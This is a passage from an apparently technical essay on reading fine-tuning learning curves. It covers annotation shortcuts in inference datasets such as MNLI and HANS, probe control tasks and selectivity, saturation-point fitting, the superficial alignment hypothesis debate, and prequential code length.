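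The argument for a confound is the same as for the recipes with nuts. Other labels could have taught the model a different skill just as quickly, and it can hardly have had all of those skills already. Li and Liu also argue against treating supervised fine-tuning as elicitation by default, because good demonstrations may teach the model behaviour it would not have produced on its own.

Whether the model already had the skill or only a good representation probably depends on whether it was using the feature before fine-tuning. If it already replied to the intended meaning of a sarcastic remark, it had the skill and lacked only the label. If the feature had no such effect on what it wrote, "good representation" is the more accurate description. A learning curve hardly helps to decide between the two. Suppose a model is equally likely to have the finished skill, only a good representation, or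 neither, and that the chances of a fast curve are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.02 respectively. A fast curve would reduce the probability of neither to 1%, but leave the finished skill at 56% and only a good representation at 43%.

### Shortcuts in inference datasets

The best-known shortcuts are in inference datasets such as MNLI, which test whether one sentence follows from another. For MNLI and the similar SNLI, crowd workers were given a sentence (the premise) and wrote three hypotheses: one that had to be true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that could not be true (contradiction). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone, so it could not check whether they followed from the premises. It still labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared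 with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MNLI it scored 52–54%, compared with about 35%.

The workers' habits left clues, known as annotation artefacts. To write a contradiction, workers often added a negation. For entailment, they replaced a specific word such as "dog" with a general one such as "animal", and for a neutral sentence, they often added a reason or purpose. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into those their classifier got right and those it got wrong. They also tested three models that, unlike the classifier, saw the premises. On SNLI, the best of these scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong.

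These models were trained on the full datasets, and it's less clear that such clues matter with only a few dozen labels. The five words most closely tied to contradiction in MNLI each appear in fewer than 8% of contradictions. A balanced sample of 32 examples has about 11 contradictions, so each word would appear in less than one of them on average. An untrained network could learn little from that. A pretrained one might learn from two or three examples that negation matters, because its representation already groups "no", "never" and "nothing" together. An untrained baseline would then fail to reveal the shortcut, because using it with so few labels requires pretraining.

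Other shortcuts depend on both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. In MNLI's training set, 2,158 pairs support this rule and 261 contradict it. They built a test set called HANS from 30,000 template-generated sentence pairs. This rule or one of two narrower versions gives the wrong answer for half of them. They then trained four models on MNLI, including BERT. All four were almost always right on the pairs where the rules worked, but mostly scored below 10% on the pairs where the rules failed, much worse than guessing.

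BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Yet the same pretrained model had done well on earlier tests of matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subject from object. So besides making a model look more skilled than it is, a shortcut can hide a skill the model already has.

Min, Yang and Wein (2025) repeated the BERT experiment with ten random seeds in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* and got 84% on MNLI but 52% on HANS, where the model answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs. GPT-4o, a more recent model that they tested without fine-tuning, also did worse on HANS, scoring 82% compared with 91% on MNLI. The two models are too different for a clean comparison, but GPT-4o's score is better evidence of skill than BERT's, because no MNLI labels could have taught it MNLI's shortcuts during the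 experiment.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, tested something closer to learning from few labels. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples from MNLI, with the three labels reduced to two, entailment and not entailment. The model scored 92.0% on held-out MNLI pairs. On HANS, it scored 99.9% where word overlap gives the right answer and 39.2% where it gives the wrong one. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 92.8%, 99.2% and 45.1% on the same three tests.

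The models are very unlikely to have learned the shortcut from pairs with complete overlap, because at the rates McCoy and colleagues counted, 1,000 random MNLI pairs would include only about six of them. Either the models generalised from partial overlap in the other pairs, or they already favoured overlap before fine-tuning. *LEVI* (2024) describes how the second could happen: features from pretraining can act as shortcuts in a new task even when the fine-tuning data contain no shortcuts, because training on those data does not suppress these features.

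The training data can make the problem worse. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, built a training set in which every entailment pair had complete overlap and no other pair did. Further training on this set pushed Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the overlap counterexamples in HANS towards zero. Training on ordinary pairs written by a language model had no such consistent effect, although complete overlap was more common in them than in MNLI.

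In another experiment, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 examples that fit two rules equally well. Each example had two inputs, such as 13 and 17, and one output, here 15, which could be reached by adding 2 to the first input or subtracting 2 from the second. The labels therefore gave no information about which rule was intended. On test cases where the rules gave different answers, the model followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. Held-out examples like the training ones could not have revealed this split, since both rules score 100% on them. When Gao and colleagues added training terms that rewarded answers consistent with a one-sentence instruction about which input to use and penalised the opposite, the model followed the intended rule at least 96% of the time, even without the instruction at test.

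### Looking for a shortcut

Gururangan and colleagues' experiment works as a general check. A researcher removes a part of the input that the skill requires, from both training and test examples, then fine-tunes the same pretrained model on the same number of labels and compares the new learning curve with the original. Talmor and colleagues ran a version of this check when they removed the sentence from their age task. If the curve for partial inputs rises just as fast, the model can predict the labels without the skill. Using the pretrained model rather than a word-based classifier matters when labels are scarce, because the classifier needs more examples to find the same clues.

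A test on partial inputs cannot detect a shortcut that requires the whole input. A classifier that never sees the premise cannot use word overlap between premise and hypothesis, so MNLI could pass this test and still have the flaw that HANS revealed. A good score on partial inputs also doesn't prove that a model given the full input relies on the same clues.

Deleting the easy examples does not reliably fix the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels. Inference datasets written by language models rather than human workers also contain such clues. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) finds that in these datasets the capitalised word "There" signals the entailment label.

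A researcher can also change the test by listing surface features that predict the labels in training, then writing test items in which those features are absent or point to the wrong answer. Talmor and colleagues did this on a small scale by training on one range of ages and testing on another. These items need to be scored separately from the ones a shortcut would get right. Gao and colleagues' Llama model scored 69.6% on HANS as a whole, which looks like a moderate skill, but it scored 99.9% on items where the surface features point to the right answer and 39.2% on items where they point to the wrong one.

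An easier option is to test on a different dataset for the same task. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) recommends this because scores on a test set built like the training set overstate what models can do. But two datasets can share a shortcut. In the study of model-written datasets, classifiers trained on hypotheses alone did much better on other model-written datasets than on SNLI. For question answering, *Think Twice* (2023) found that models trained directly on the datasets researchers use as outside tests still relied on biased features more than people do, so a better score on an outside test can come from a different shortcut.

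New test items rule out only the features that someone thought to list. Failing them doesn't show that the pretrained model lacked the skill, and BERT's 0% is an example of this. A model that has learned a simple but genuine rule will pass all of these tests, no matter how little it knew beforehand.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on arbitrary labels to separate what a probe can learn from what was already in the larger model. Probes are small classifiers trained on a larger model's frozen representations, in this case those of ELMo, a 2018 language model. The real task was to tag each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech.

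For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever its role in the sentence. A probe can learn this only by memorising each word's tag. They trained the same probe on the same sentences with each set of tags, and defined

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

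The probes below trained on about 40,000 sentences.

| Representation | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | With a hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is poor evidence about ELMo. The linear probes on ELMo's second layer and on the untrained network were only 0.3 points apart on the real task, but almost 11 points apart in selectivity. The probe on the untrained network came so close on the real task because that network made words easier to memorise.

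The same idea works for a learning curve if the arbitrary labels follow a pattern that carries over to new examples. If each exam question gets its own coin toss, no learner can beat 50% on held-out questions, and the control is useless. The researcher can instead toss a coin once for each subject, so that, for example, all chemistry questions are "yes" and all law questions are "no". Fine-tuning separately on these labels and on the real ones, with the same questions and the same values of N, gives two curves. The selectivity at each N is the gap between them.

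Researchers still adapt these controls to the models they study. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants of early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

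A task with a shortcut can have high selectivity, because a shortcut such as sentence length is much easier to learn than a list of arbitrary word tags. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the property and low selectivity to be inconclusive, but for learning curves the first claim is too strong. Shortcuts are a bigger problem when there are fewer labels. Hewitt and Liang found that training on fewer sentences raised selectivity for parts of speech, since memorising takes more examples than learning a general rule. With a few dozen labels, accuracy will be higher on almost any task with a simple rule than on a control that requires memorising.

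Low selectivity can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a pretrained model with a prompt in place of a separate probe. The prompted model scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By selectivity, prompting was the worst of the methods compared, although other tests in the paper had suggested the opposite. A pretrained representation can help with random labels, for instance by making each word easy to identify, but control tasks assume that it cannot. *Probing via Prompting* attributes the contradiction to this assumption.

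*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal learner would only memorise each word's tag. Selectivity also depends on the probe's settings, and Hewitt and Liang had to tune them to get selective probes with hidden layers. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) argues that measuring description length makes this tuning unnecessary.

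### Matching difficulty

A better control would be as hard as the real task but impossible for the model to have met. It would also provide the number that the likelihood ratio needs, the chance of a fast curve without the skill. For a grammar task, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Invent many small languages, each with its own agreement rule, after the model's training data were collected.
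2. Keep the rules that are about as hard as the English one, for example because an untrained network needs a similar number of labels to learn them.
3. Fine-tune the pretrained model on each of these and count how often the curve is fast.

Many invented tasks are needed to show that fast curves are rare on them. If none of 20 tasks gives a fast curve, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of one is still 14%. Supporting the 2% in the table of likelihood ratios would take about 150 tasks with no fast curves. The invented rules must also be new in substance. A model that has learned agreement in forty human languages has already learned most of an invented agreement rule, even if every word in it is new.

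Matching for difficulty is the weakest step, because no measure of difficulty is independent of the learner. Even among untrained networks, architecture affects what is easy to learn. In McCoy and colleagues' experiments, a model that received each sentence as a parse tree did better on some of the counterexamples than two other models trained on the same data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) cites Hermann and Lampinen's finding that when two features of an image predict the label equally well, a network typically favours the one that was easier to read from its representation before training. In some cases, the networks preferred a less predictive feature because its relation to the label was simpler.

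The length of a rule depends on the language it is written in, so it is a less neutral measure of difficulty than it looks. Translating between two programming languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. That number is negligible for very long rules, but it can exceed the information in 32 labels. A short rule can also be hard to learn. Standard neural networks struggle to learn from examples whether a string of 50 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, even though the rule takes one line to state. Human judgement is no better a guide, since people find it easier to recognize sarcasm than to multiply four-digit numbers.

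The right learner for matching would be the pretrained model without the skill, but that model isn't available. Matching with an untrained network doesn't account for any help the pretrained representation gives in learning the task. Matching with a smaller pretrained model accounts for some of that help, but the smaller model may already have part of the skill.

A researcher can at least match the tasks for difficulty using several different learners and report the range of results. Suppose 5% of the invented tasks give fast curves when matched using an untrained network, and 40% do when matched using a small pretrained model. If the odds start even and a model with the skill has a 0.9 chance of a fast curve, then seeing one raises the probability that the model had the skill to 95% using the untrained network, but only to 69% using the small pretrained model.

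## What it means when the curve flattens

The argument from few labels depends on how quickly a learning curve rises, but researchers also draw conclusions from where it levels off. If accuracy hardly improves after 100 labels, those labels may have elicited all the skill the model already had. If accuracy is still improving at 10,000 labels, fine-tuning may be teaching the model something new. Both conclusions depend on where the curve levels off, which is affected by several of the researcher's choices.

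### Estimating the saturation point

According to *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, researchers most often fit a learning curve with an inverse power law:

$$\text{error}(N)=a+bN^{-c}$$

Here $a$ is the error that would remain with unlimited labels, $b$ sets the size of the rest, and $c$ sets how quickly the rest shrinks. If $e_0$ is the model's error before fine-tuning, the attainable gain is $e_0-a$. One definition of the saturation point is the number of labels that yields 95% of this gain, which leaves $bN^{-c}$ equal to the other 5%:

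$$N_{95}=\left(\frac{b}{0.05\,(e_0-a)}\right)^{1/c}$$

Suppose a model starts at 50% error on a balanced yes/no task, and its error falls to 30% with 16 labels, 14% with 64 and 10% with 256. Quadrupling the labels removes 16 percentage points the first time and 4 the second. The second improvement is a quarter of the first, so $c=1$ in the error curve $a + bn^{-c}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. Solving for the other two unknowns gives $a=8.7$ and $b=341$. The attainable gain is therefore $50-8.7=41.3$ points. The model has achieved 95% of it when its error is within 2.07 points of $a$, which takes $N_{95}=341/2.07$, or about 165 labels.

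The researcher then adds a run with 4,096 labels. The fit predicts an error of 8.8%, but the measured error is 5%. A new curve through the points at 16, 256 and 4,096 labels has $c=0.5$, $a=3.3$ and $b=107$. Its saturation point is about 2,090 labels, almost 13 times the earlier estimate. The new curve misses the measurement at 64 labels by 2.7 points, which is within the sampling error of a 500-question test.

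The point where the curve flattens also depends on the metric. Suppose each answer requires five yes/no judgements and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the mistakes are independent and the curve fitted to single judgements still holds, the share of correct answers rises from 3% before fine-tuning towards a maximum of 64%. Reaching 95% of that rise takes 386 labels, compared with 165 for a single judgement. Multi-step reasoning can therefore seem to level off later than a one-step skill even when both depend on the same underlying accuracy.

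Fits to real data are also unstable. In *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) fitted this formula 100 times to resampled results for an image classifier at four training sizes. The estimated error at the largest size stayed stable, but the estimated floor $a$ varied widely. They prefer to report the error at a stated N and a measure of how much it would change with more or less data.

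Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, had 127 graduate students follow the same protocol independently, each on three datasets. Even with the same random seed, the fitted $c$ typically varied by about 14% from one student to another, because the protocol left some details of data preparation open. This variation greatly changes the estimate of how many examples it takes to approach saturation. With $c=0.5$, removing 95% of the error above the floor takes 400 times as many examples. If $c$ is 14% higher or lower, that multiple becomes about 190 or about 1,100, respectively.

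*Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022) reports a $c$ of 0.62 for the share of wrong answers and 0.58 for cross-entropy, which also reflects the model's confidence. Fitting the same data by a different method changed the estimate by up to 8%. The curve had not reached a floor at 9,000 images.

The power law is least trustworthy with a few dozen labels. Viering and Loog note that it may fail at small sample sizes, where a network may do no better than guess. *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024) proposes a different formula for fine-tuning:

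$$L(N)=\frac{B}{D_l+N^{\beta}}+E$$

$L$ is the loss on new examples, $E$ is its floor, and $D_l$ is the "pre-learned data size", the amount of task data the pretraining was equivalent to. While $N^\beta$ is small compared with $D_l$, extra labels barely reduce the loss. The curve is therefore flat at both the start and the end, and a researcher who stops at 64 labels could mistake one flat part for the other.

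Under the same formula, early saturation can mean that a model had less prior skill. A model reaches 95% of its attainable gain when $N^\beta=19D_l$. If the other terms stay the same, a model that learned more about the task in pretraining (a larger $D_l$) therefore saturates later, even though it needs fewer labels to reach any given loss.

Many papers judge saturation from a plot instead of fitting a curve. *SFT-TA* (2025) puts it near 300 examples after testing up to 900. *SWE-Master* (2026), which trained software-engineering agents on up to 60,000 examples, puts it near 48,000. A saturation point judged this way always lies within the range tested, and testing with more examples might have changed either estimate.

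### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made early saturation part of a general claim about language models. They fine-tuned LLaMa 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, most of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Human judges compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with GPT-4 on 300 test prompts and found LIMA's answers at least as good in 43% of cases. The judges also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

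Zhou and colleagues took these results as strong support for their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a model well.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve its answers, which ChatGPT rated for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 6. But with the number of examples fixed at 2,000, filtering for quality raised the rating by half a point, and varied questions worked better than "how to" questions alone. The level at which a curve flattens can therefore depend on the training data as well as on what the model learned in pretraining.

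Zhou and colleagues' best evidence for elicitation comes from conversation. They trained LIMA on 1,000 examples that included no dialogues. The model could still hold a coherent conversation, but it often lost track within three exchanges. After they added 30 dialogues and retrained it, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues can hardly have taught the model the content of those replies. However, the test covered only ten conversations.

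The main weakness is the metric, because judges chose whichever whole answer they preferred, which rewards clarity and tone as well as correctness. Measuring loss would also have given a different result, since LIMA's loss on held-out text got worse during training while ChatGPT's ratings of its answers improved.

### Format settles before reasoning

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) repeated the experiment on tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on school mathematics (GSM8K), questions that require combining two facts (SubQA), programming and instruction following. They trained the smaller models on 0, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, as far as each dataset allowed, for three epochs each.

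They fitted accuracy with $A=kN^{1/m}$, where a larger $m$ means a flatter curve. The table gives their coefficients for Llama-3-8B and the accuracies these imply. Conifer and Dolly are two training sets for the same instruction-following test.

| Task | $k$ | $m$ | At 100 examples | At 1,000 | At the full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.47 | 7.66 | 36% | 48% | 62% (7,500) |
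| Combining facts | 11.54 | 7.77 | 21% | 28% | 32% (2,700) |
| Programming | 27.14 | 23.43 | 33% | 36% | 40% (10,000) |
| Instructions, Conifer | 31.06 | 11.90 | 46% | 56% | 64% (5,000) |
| Instructions, Dolly | 30.94 | 21.12 | 38% | 43% | 49% (15,000) |

The mathematics curve is still rising after 1,000 examples. The programming curve is much flatter, with a hundredfold increase in data adding only about 7 points. But none of these curves can have a saturation point, because $kN^{1/m}$ grows without limit. The formula for mathematics passes 100% accuracy at about 280,000 examples. A good fit therefore shows steady improvement over the range tested, but not where it would stop.

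To find out what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the wrong answers of models trained on 0, 100, 1,000 and all the examples. It checked each answer for format and reasoning errors, and in mathematics also for calculation errors. Format errors had largely leveled off by 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more training examples.

The paper also reports that the total number of mistakes closely tracked reasoning errors, with an $r^2$ of 0.98 for mathematics and 0.99 for combining facts on Llama-3-8B. An $r^2$ of 1 would mean that one count predicts the other perfectly. For format errors, the figures were 0.93 and 0.83. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the difference between 0.98 and 0.93 means little with only four training sizes, and most wrong answers contain a reasoning error anyway, so the two counts largely overlap.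 The separate error counts are stronger evidence because only one of them levels off.

Results can also depend heavily on the metric. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's comparison prompt, it rated the LIMA copy better 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy better 0.24% of the time. A curve based on these ratings could flatten while most of the answers were still wrong.

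Raghavendra and colleagues call the superficial alignment hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification", but part of their disagreement with Zhou and colleagues is about what the hypothesis claims. Raghavendra and colleagues take it to include the claim that a few examples can saturate performance on a task, whereas Zhou and colleagues claimed that a small set of examples could tune a model well enough. A curve that flattens only after many examples counts against the first claim much more than the second.

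It also doesn't establish that the later examples taught the model to reason. A base model that solves a problem in one attempt out of twenty can already produce the solution, and further training may only make it do so more reliably, which Li and Liu would call elicitation. Sampling many answers from the base model would help show which problems it could already solve. In a later summary of this work, Raghavendra grants that many of a base model's capabilities are hard to use, so it is difficult to tell whether the model has learned them at all.

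Some of the improvement between 100 and 7,500 examples could also come from longer training. Raghavendra and colleagues used larger batches for larger datasets, but training still involved about 150 updates on 100 examples, 375 on 1,000 and 1,400 on 7,500. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) held the number of updates fixed for Olmo3-7B and found that repeating a small set of worked solutions did much better than using more distinct ones. Performance levelled off once the model had almost memorised the training text.

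Still, other work supports the distinction between format and reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a small amount of training on form alone taught a one-billion-parameter model the structure of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples are often enough to improve or elicit reasoning, and that adding more sometimes makes it worse. Whether reasoning saturates early seems to depend on the choice of training examples.

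Raghavendra and colleagues also challenged the claim that all knowledge comes from pretraining. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 100 news events from after its training data ended. It then correctly answered 65 of 100 direct questions about the events and 37 of 100 that required a further step. A copy that had first been fine-tuned on reasoning questions about older facts scored 81 and 55. The direct questions were part of the training data, so those scores mostly reflect memorisation. The 18-point gain on the harder questions is better evidence that the earlier fine-tuning improved the model's ability to use new facts.

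### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that the dispute persists because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. They replace both with the length of a computer program. A task $T$ consists of possible inputs, how often each occurs, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that achieves at least that score on average:

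$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P)\geq\delta\}$$

The complexity conditional on a model, $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$, has the same definition, except that the program may use the model's weights $\theta$ without counting their length. The difference between the two,

$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta),$$

is the information that the model contains about the task at that score. A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably have to be very long, since it needs to handle English as well as arithmetic. With a language model to call on, a few lines of instructions might be enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the superficial alignment hypothesis accordingly: many tasks of practical interest are complex on their own but have low complexity given a pretrained model.

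No general method can compute the length of the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short ones. Some programs add a prompt with instructions or solved examples. Others contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them. A third kind contains adapter weights, a small set of trained parameters added to the model. The researchers used the model itself to compress the text in a program. They counted the Python script toward the program's length, but not the standard software libraries it calls.

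The tests covered SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B on three tasks: GSM8K mathematics problems, translation from English to French, and following instructions that software can check, such as avoiding commas. The pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. Most of a program that short is the Python script, which takes 3,704 bits to prompt the model or 2,832 to fine-tune it on examples. With about 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, Olmo3 32B reached 78.4%. For Olmo3 7B, 3,992 bits raised the translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

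A small program can still take many labels to learn. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate that the mathematics training set contains about 30 million bits across 395,000 examples, or 76 bits per example. At that average rate, 151 kilobytes would hold about 16,000 examples. They trained their adapters on the full dataset but counted only the finished weights toward program size.

The best score found for Olmo3 7B with random weights was 1.1% on mathematics and 26.6% on instructions. After pretraining, the best scores were 67.6% and 68.5%, but reaching them took programs of about 5 million and 25 million bits. Post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant, improved scores further. For SmolLM3, it raised the best score from 58.4% to 82.8% on mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instructions. After post-training, increasing program size beyond 10,000 bits hardly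 affected the score.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. But post-training for both models included training data for GSM8K and the instruction test, which may explain part of the effect. They tested two more tasks to separate out this influence.

### What late saturation and upper bounds leave open

This version of the hypothesis specifies a score, so late saturation does not refute it. Complexity cannot fall as the required score rises, so a program of a few kilobytes may be enough for 72% on mathematics while 95% requires gigabytes. Olmo3 32B got most of its improvement from a very short program, and even the largest programs did not substantially improve on 78.4%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that saturating the task may take considerably more information. Raghavendra and colleagues'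 rising curve is compatible with both the hypothesis and these results.

The restated hypothesis is hard to refute. It claims that *many* tasks have a *relatively* short program for a *relatively* high score, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to set these quantities. Their method can also support the hypothesis by finding short programs, but it can't count decisively against it, because failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists.

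The same problem affects the comparison between training stages. For pretrained SmolLM3, mathematics performance levelled off only at about 50 billion bits. That is roughly the size of the model's weights, with 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so the program appears to contain an entire fine-tuned copy of the model. A program could instead contain the compressed training data, which takes up about 30 million bits, and repeat the fine-tuning. If the run is reproducible, the true complexity is less than a thousandth of the estimate. The fall in complexity after post-training may therefore be much smaller than estimated.

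These results also don't establish how complex the tasks are without a model. The 1.1% score from random weights shows that the programs Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried didn't work, but not that no short program exists. They acknowledge that they cannot measure $I(T_\delta;\theta)$ for this reason. Still, it would be surprising if a few kilobytes were enough to solve school mathematics without a language model.

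A short program also doesn't show whether the model already had the whole skill or only parts that the program helped it combine. Prompting makes it somewhat easier to tell which, because a few instructions that don't change the weights can teach the model less than a program that fine-tunes it on thousands of examples.

### Five explanations for an early plateau

Suppose a model's accuracy on a yes/no task stops improving at 88% after 64 labels. The labels may have fully elicited a latent skill that gives the right answer 88% of the time, but at least four other explanations fit the same curve.

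A learning curve may flatten at 88% accuracy because the model relies on a shortcut that predicts only that share of the labels. It may also flatten because of labeling errors, since even a perfect model scores only 90% if one test label in ten is wrong. Hoiem and colleagues attribute the error that remains when a curve flattens to such noise and to bias, which arises when a classifier cannot represent the right rule. The curve shows only the combined effect of noise and bias.

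Training too few parameters can cause bias. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested a method that trains only Olmo3 7B's output layer, the model's mathematics scores were well below those achieved with other programs. Chen and colleagues (2025), who proposed the method, had taken such low scores to mean that reasoning requires more than superficial knowledge. But the knowledge might be present in a form that the output layer alone cannot use.

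Finally, the benchmark may have a ceiling. A rating scale that ends at 6 cannot measure improvement beyond 6, and a test may contain only questions the model already answers correctly and a few that nobody could answer from the information given.

Four measurements separate these explanations. The table gives the most useful one for each pair.

| | Shortcut exhausted | Label noise | Too few trainable parameters | Benchmark ceiling |
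|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence fully elicited | Items where the shortcut fails | Relabelling | Training more weights | Harder items or a finer score |
| Shortcut exhausted | | Relabelling | Items where the shortcut fails | Items where the shortcut fails |
| Label noise | | | Relabelling | Relabelling |
| Too few trainable parameters | | | | Training more weights |

A model that relies on a suspected shortcut will score lower on items where the shortcut fails, like those in HANS, than on other items. A model that has the skill, or one limited by its trainable parameters, should score about the same on both.

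Relabelling means having experts check the test labels without seeing the model's answers. If noise caused the plateau, most of the apparent errors will turn out to be correct answers, and the corrected score will rise. On a 500-question test, 88% accuracy leaves 60 apparent errors. If 25 of those answers prove correct, the score rises to 93%. The experts also need to check a random sample of the answers marked correct, because otherwise the correction can only raise the score. Noise in the training labels requires a separate check, such as retraining on the same examples with corrected labels.

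If the curve flattened because the original run trained too few of the weights, training more of them on the same 64 labels should raise the plateau. It should make little difference if the run had already fully elicited the skill or if the score had reached a ceiling. A higher plateau is still ambiguous, because training more weights might let the model learn something new as well as use what it already had.

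Harder items, or a score that takes the model's confidence into account, can reveal improvement that the original test missed. If the new curve keeps rising beyond 64 labels, the original test had hit its ceiling. If the new curve flattens at the same point, it is more likely that the labels fully elicited the skill, especially when a test without fine-tuning, such as Ye and colleagues' sentence completions, predicts the height of the plateau.

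The training method can also cause a plateau. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, on models that process both images and text. With 1,000 to 5,000 examples, supervised fine-tuning did better. Between 10,000 and 20,000, its results levelled off or got slightly worse, while reinforcement learning kept improving the models. A researcher who tried only supervised fine-tuning could have mistaken its plateau for the limit of what the models could do.

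## Counting in bits what the labels taught

Labels to threshold gives every label the same weight, although a model learns more from some labels than from others. Training on a label that the model already predicts with near certainty changes little. For a finer count, researchers measure each label in bits, with more bits for labels to which the model assigned a lower probability just before training on them. To estimate what the labels taught, they subtract the bits that new labels would still require after training.

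### Loss as the length of a message

Suppose Alice has emails labelled "spam" or "not spam", Bob has the same emails without the labels, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same model, she can base the code on its predictions, so that likely labels get short codes. A label with probability $p$ under the model then takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit at 50%, 0.2 bits at 87% and 4.3 bits at 5%. This is also the model's cross-entropy loss on the label, which fine-tuning normally minimizes. An average loss of 0.2 bits therefore means that Alice could send the labels of 100 new emails in about 20 bits.

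If Alice used a model that she had already trained on these labels, she would also have to send Bob the trained model, which could take billions of bits. Prequential (predictive sequential) coding avoids this. Alice and Bob start with identical copies of a model and agree on every detail of the training procedure, including the random seed. Alice encodes the first label using the model's current prediction, and Bob decodes it. Both then train their copies on that label, which keeps the copies identical, and move on to the next one. At the end, Bob has all the labels and the trained model. The prequential code length is the total number of bits Alice sent:

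$$L_{\text{preq}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here $p_{i-1}$ is the model's prediction after training on the first $i-1$ labels. On average, this sum is the area under a learning curve that plots loss instead of accuracy. A model that learns from few labels has a short code, because it already predicts well when most of the labels arrive.

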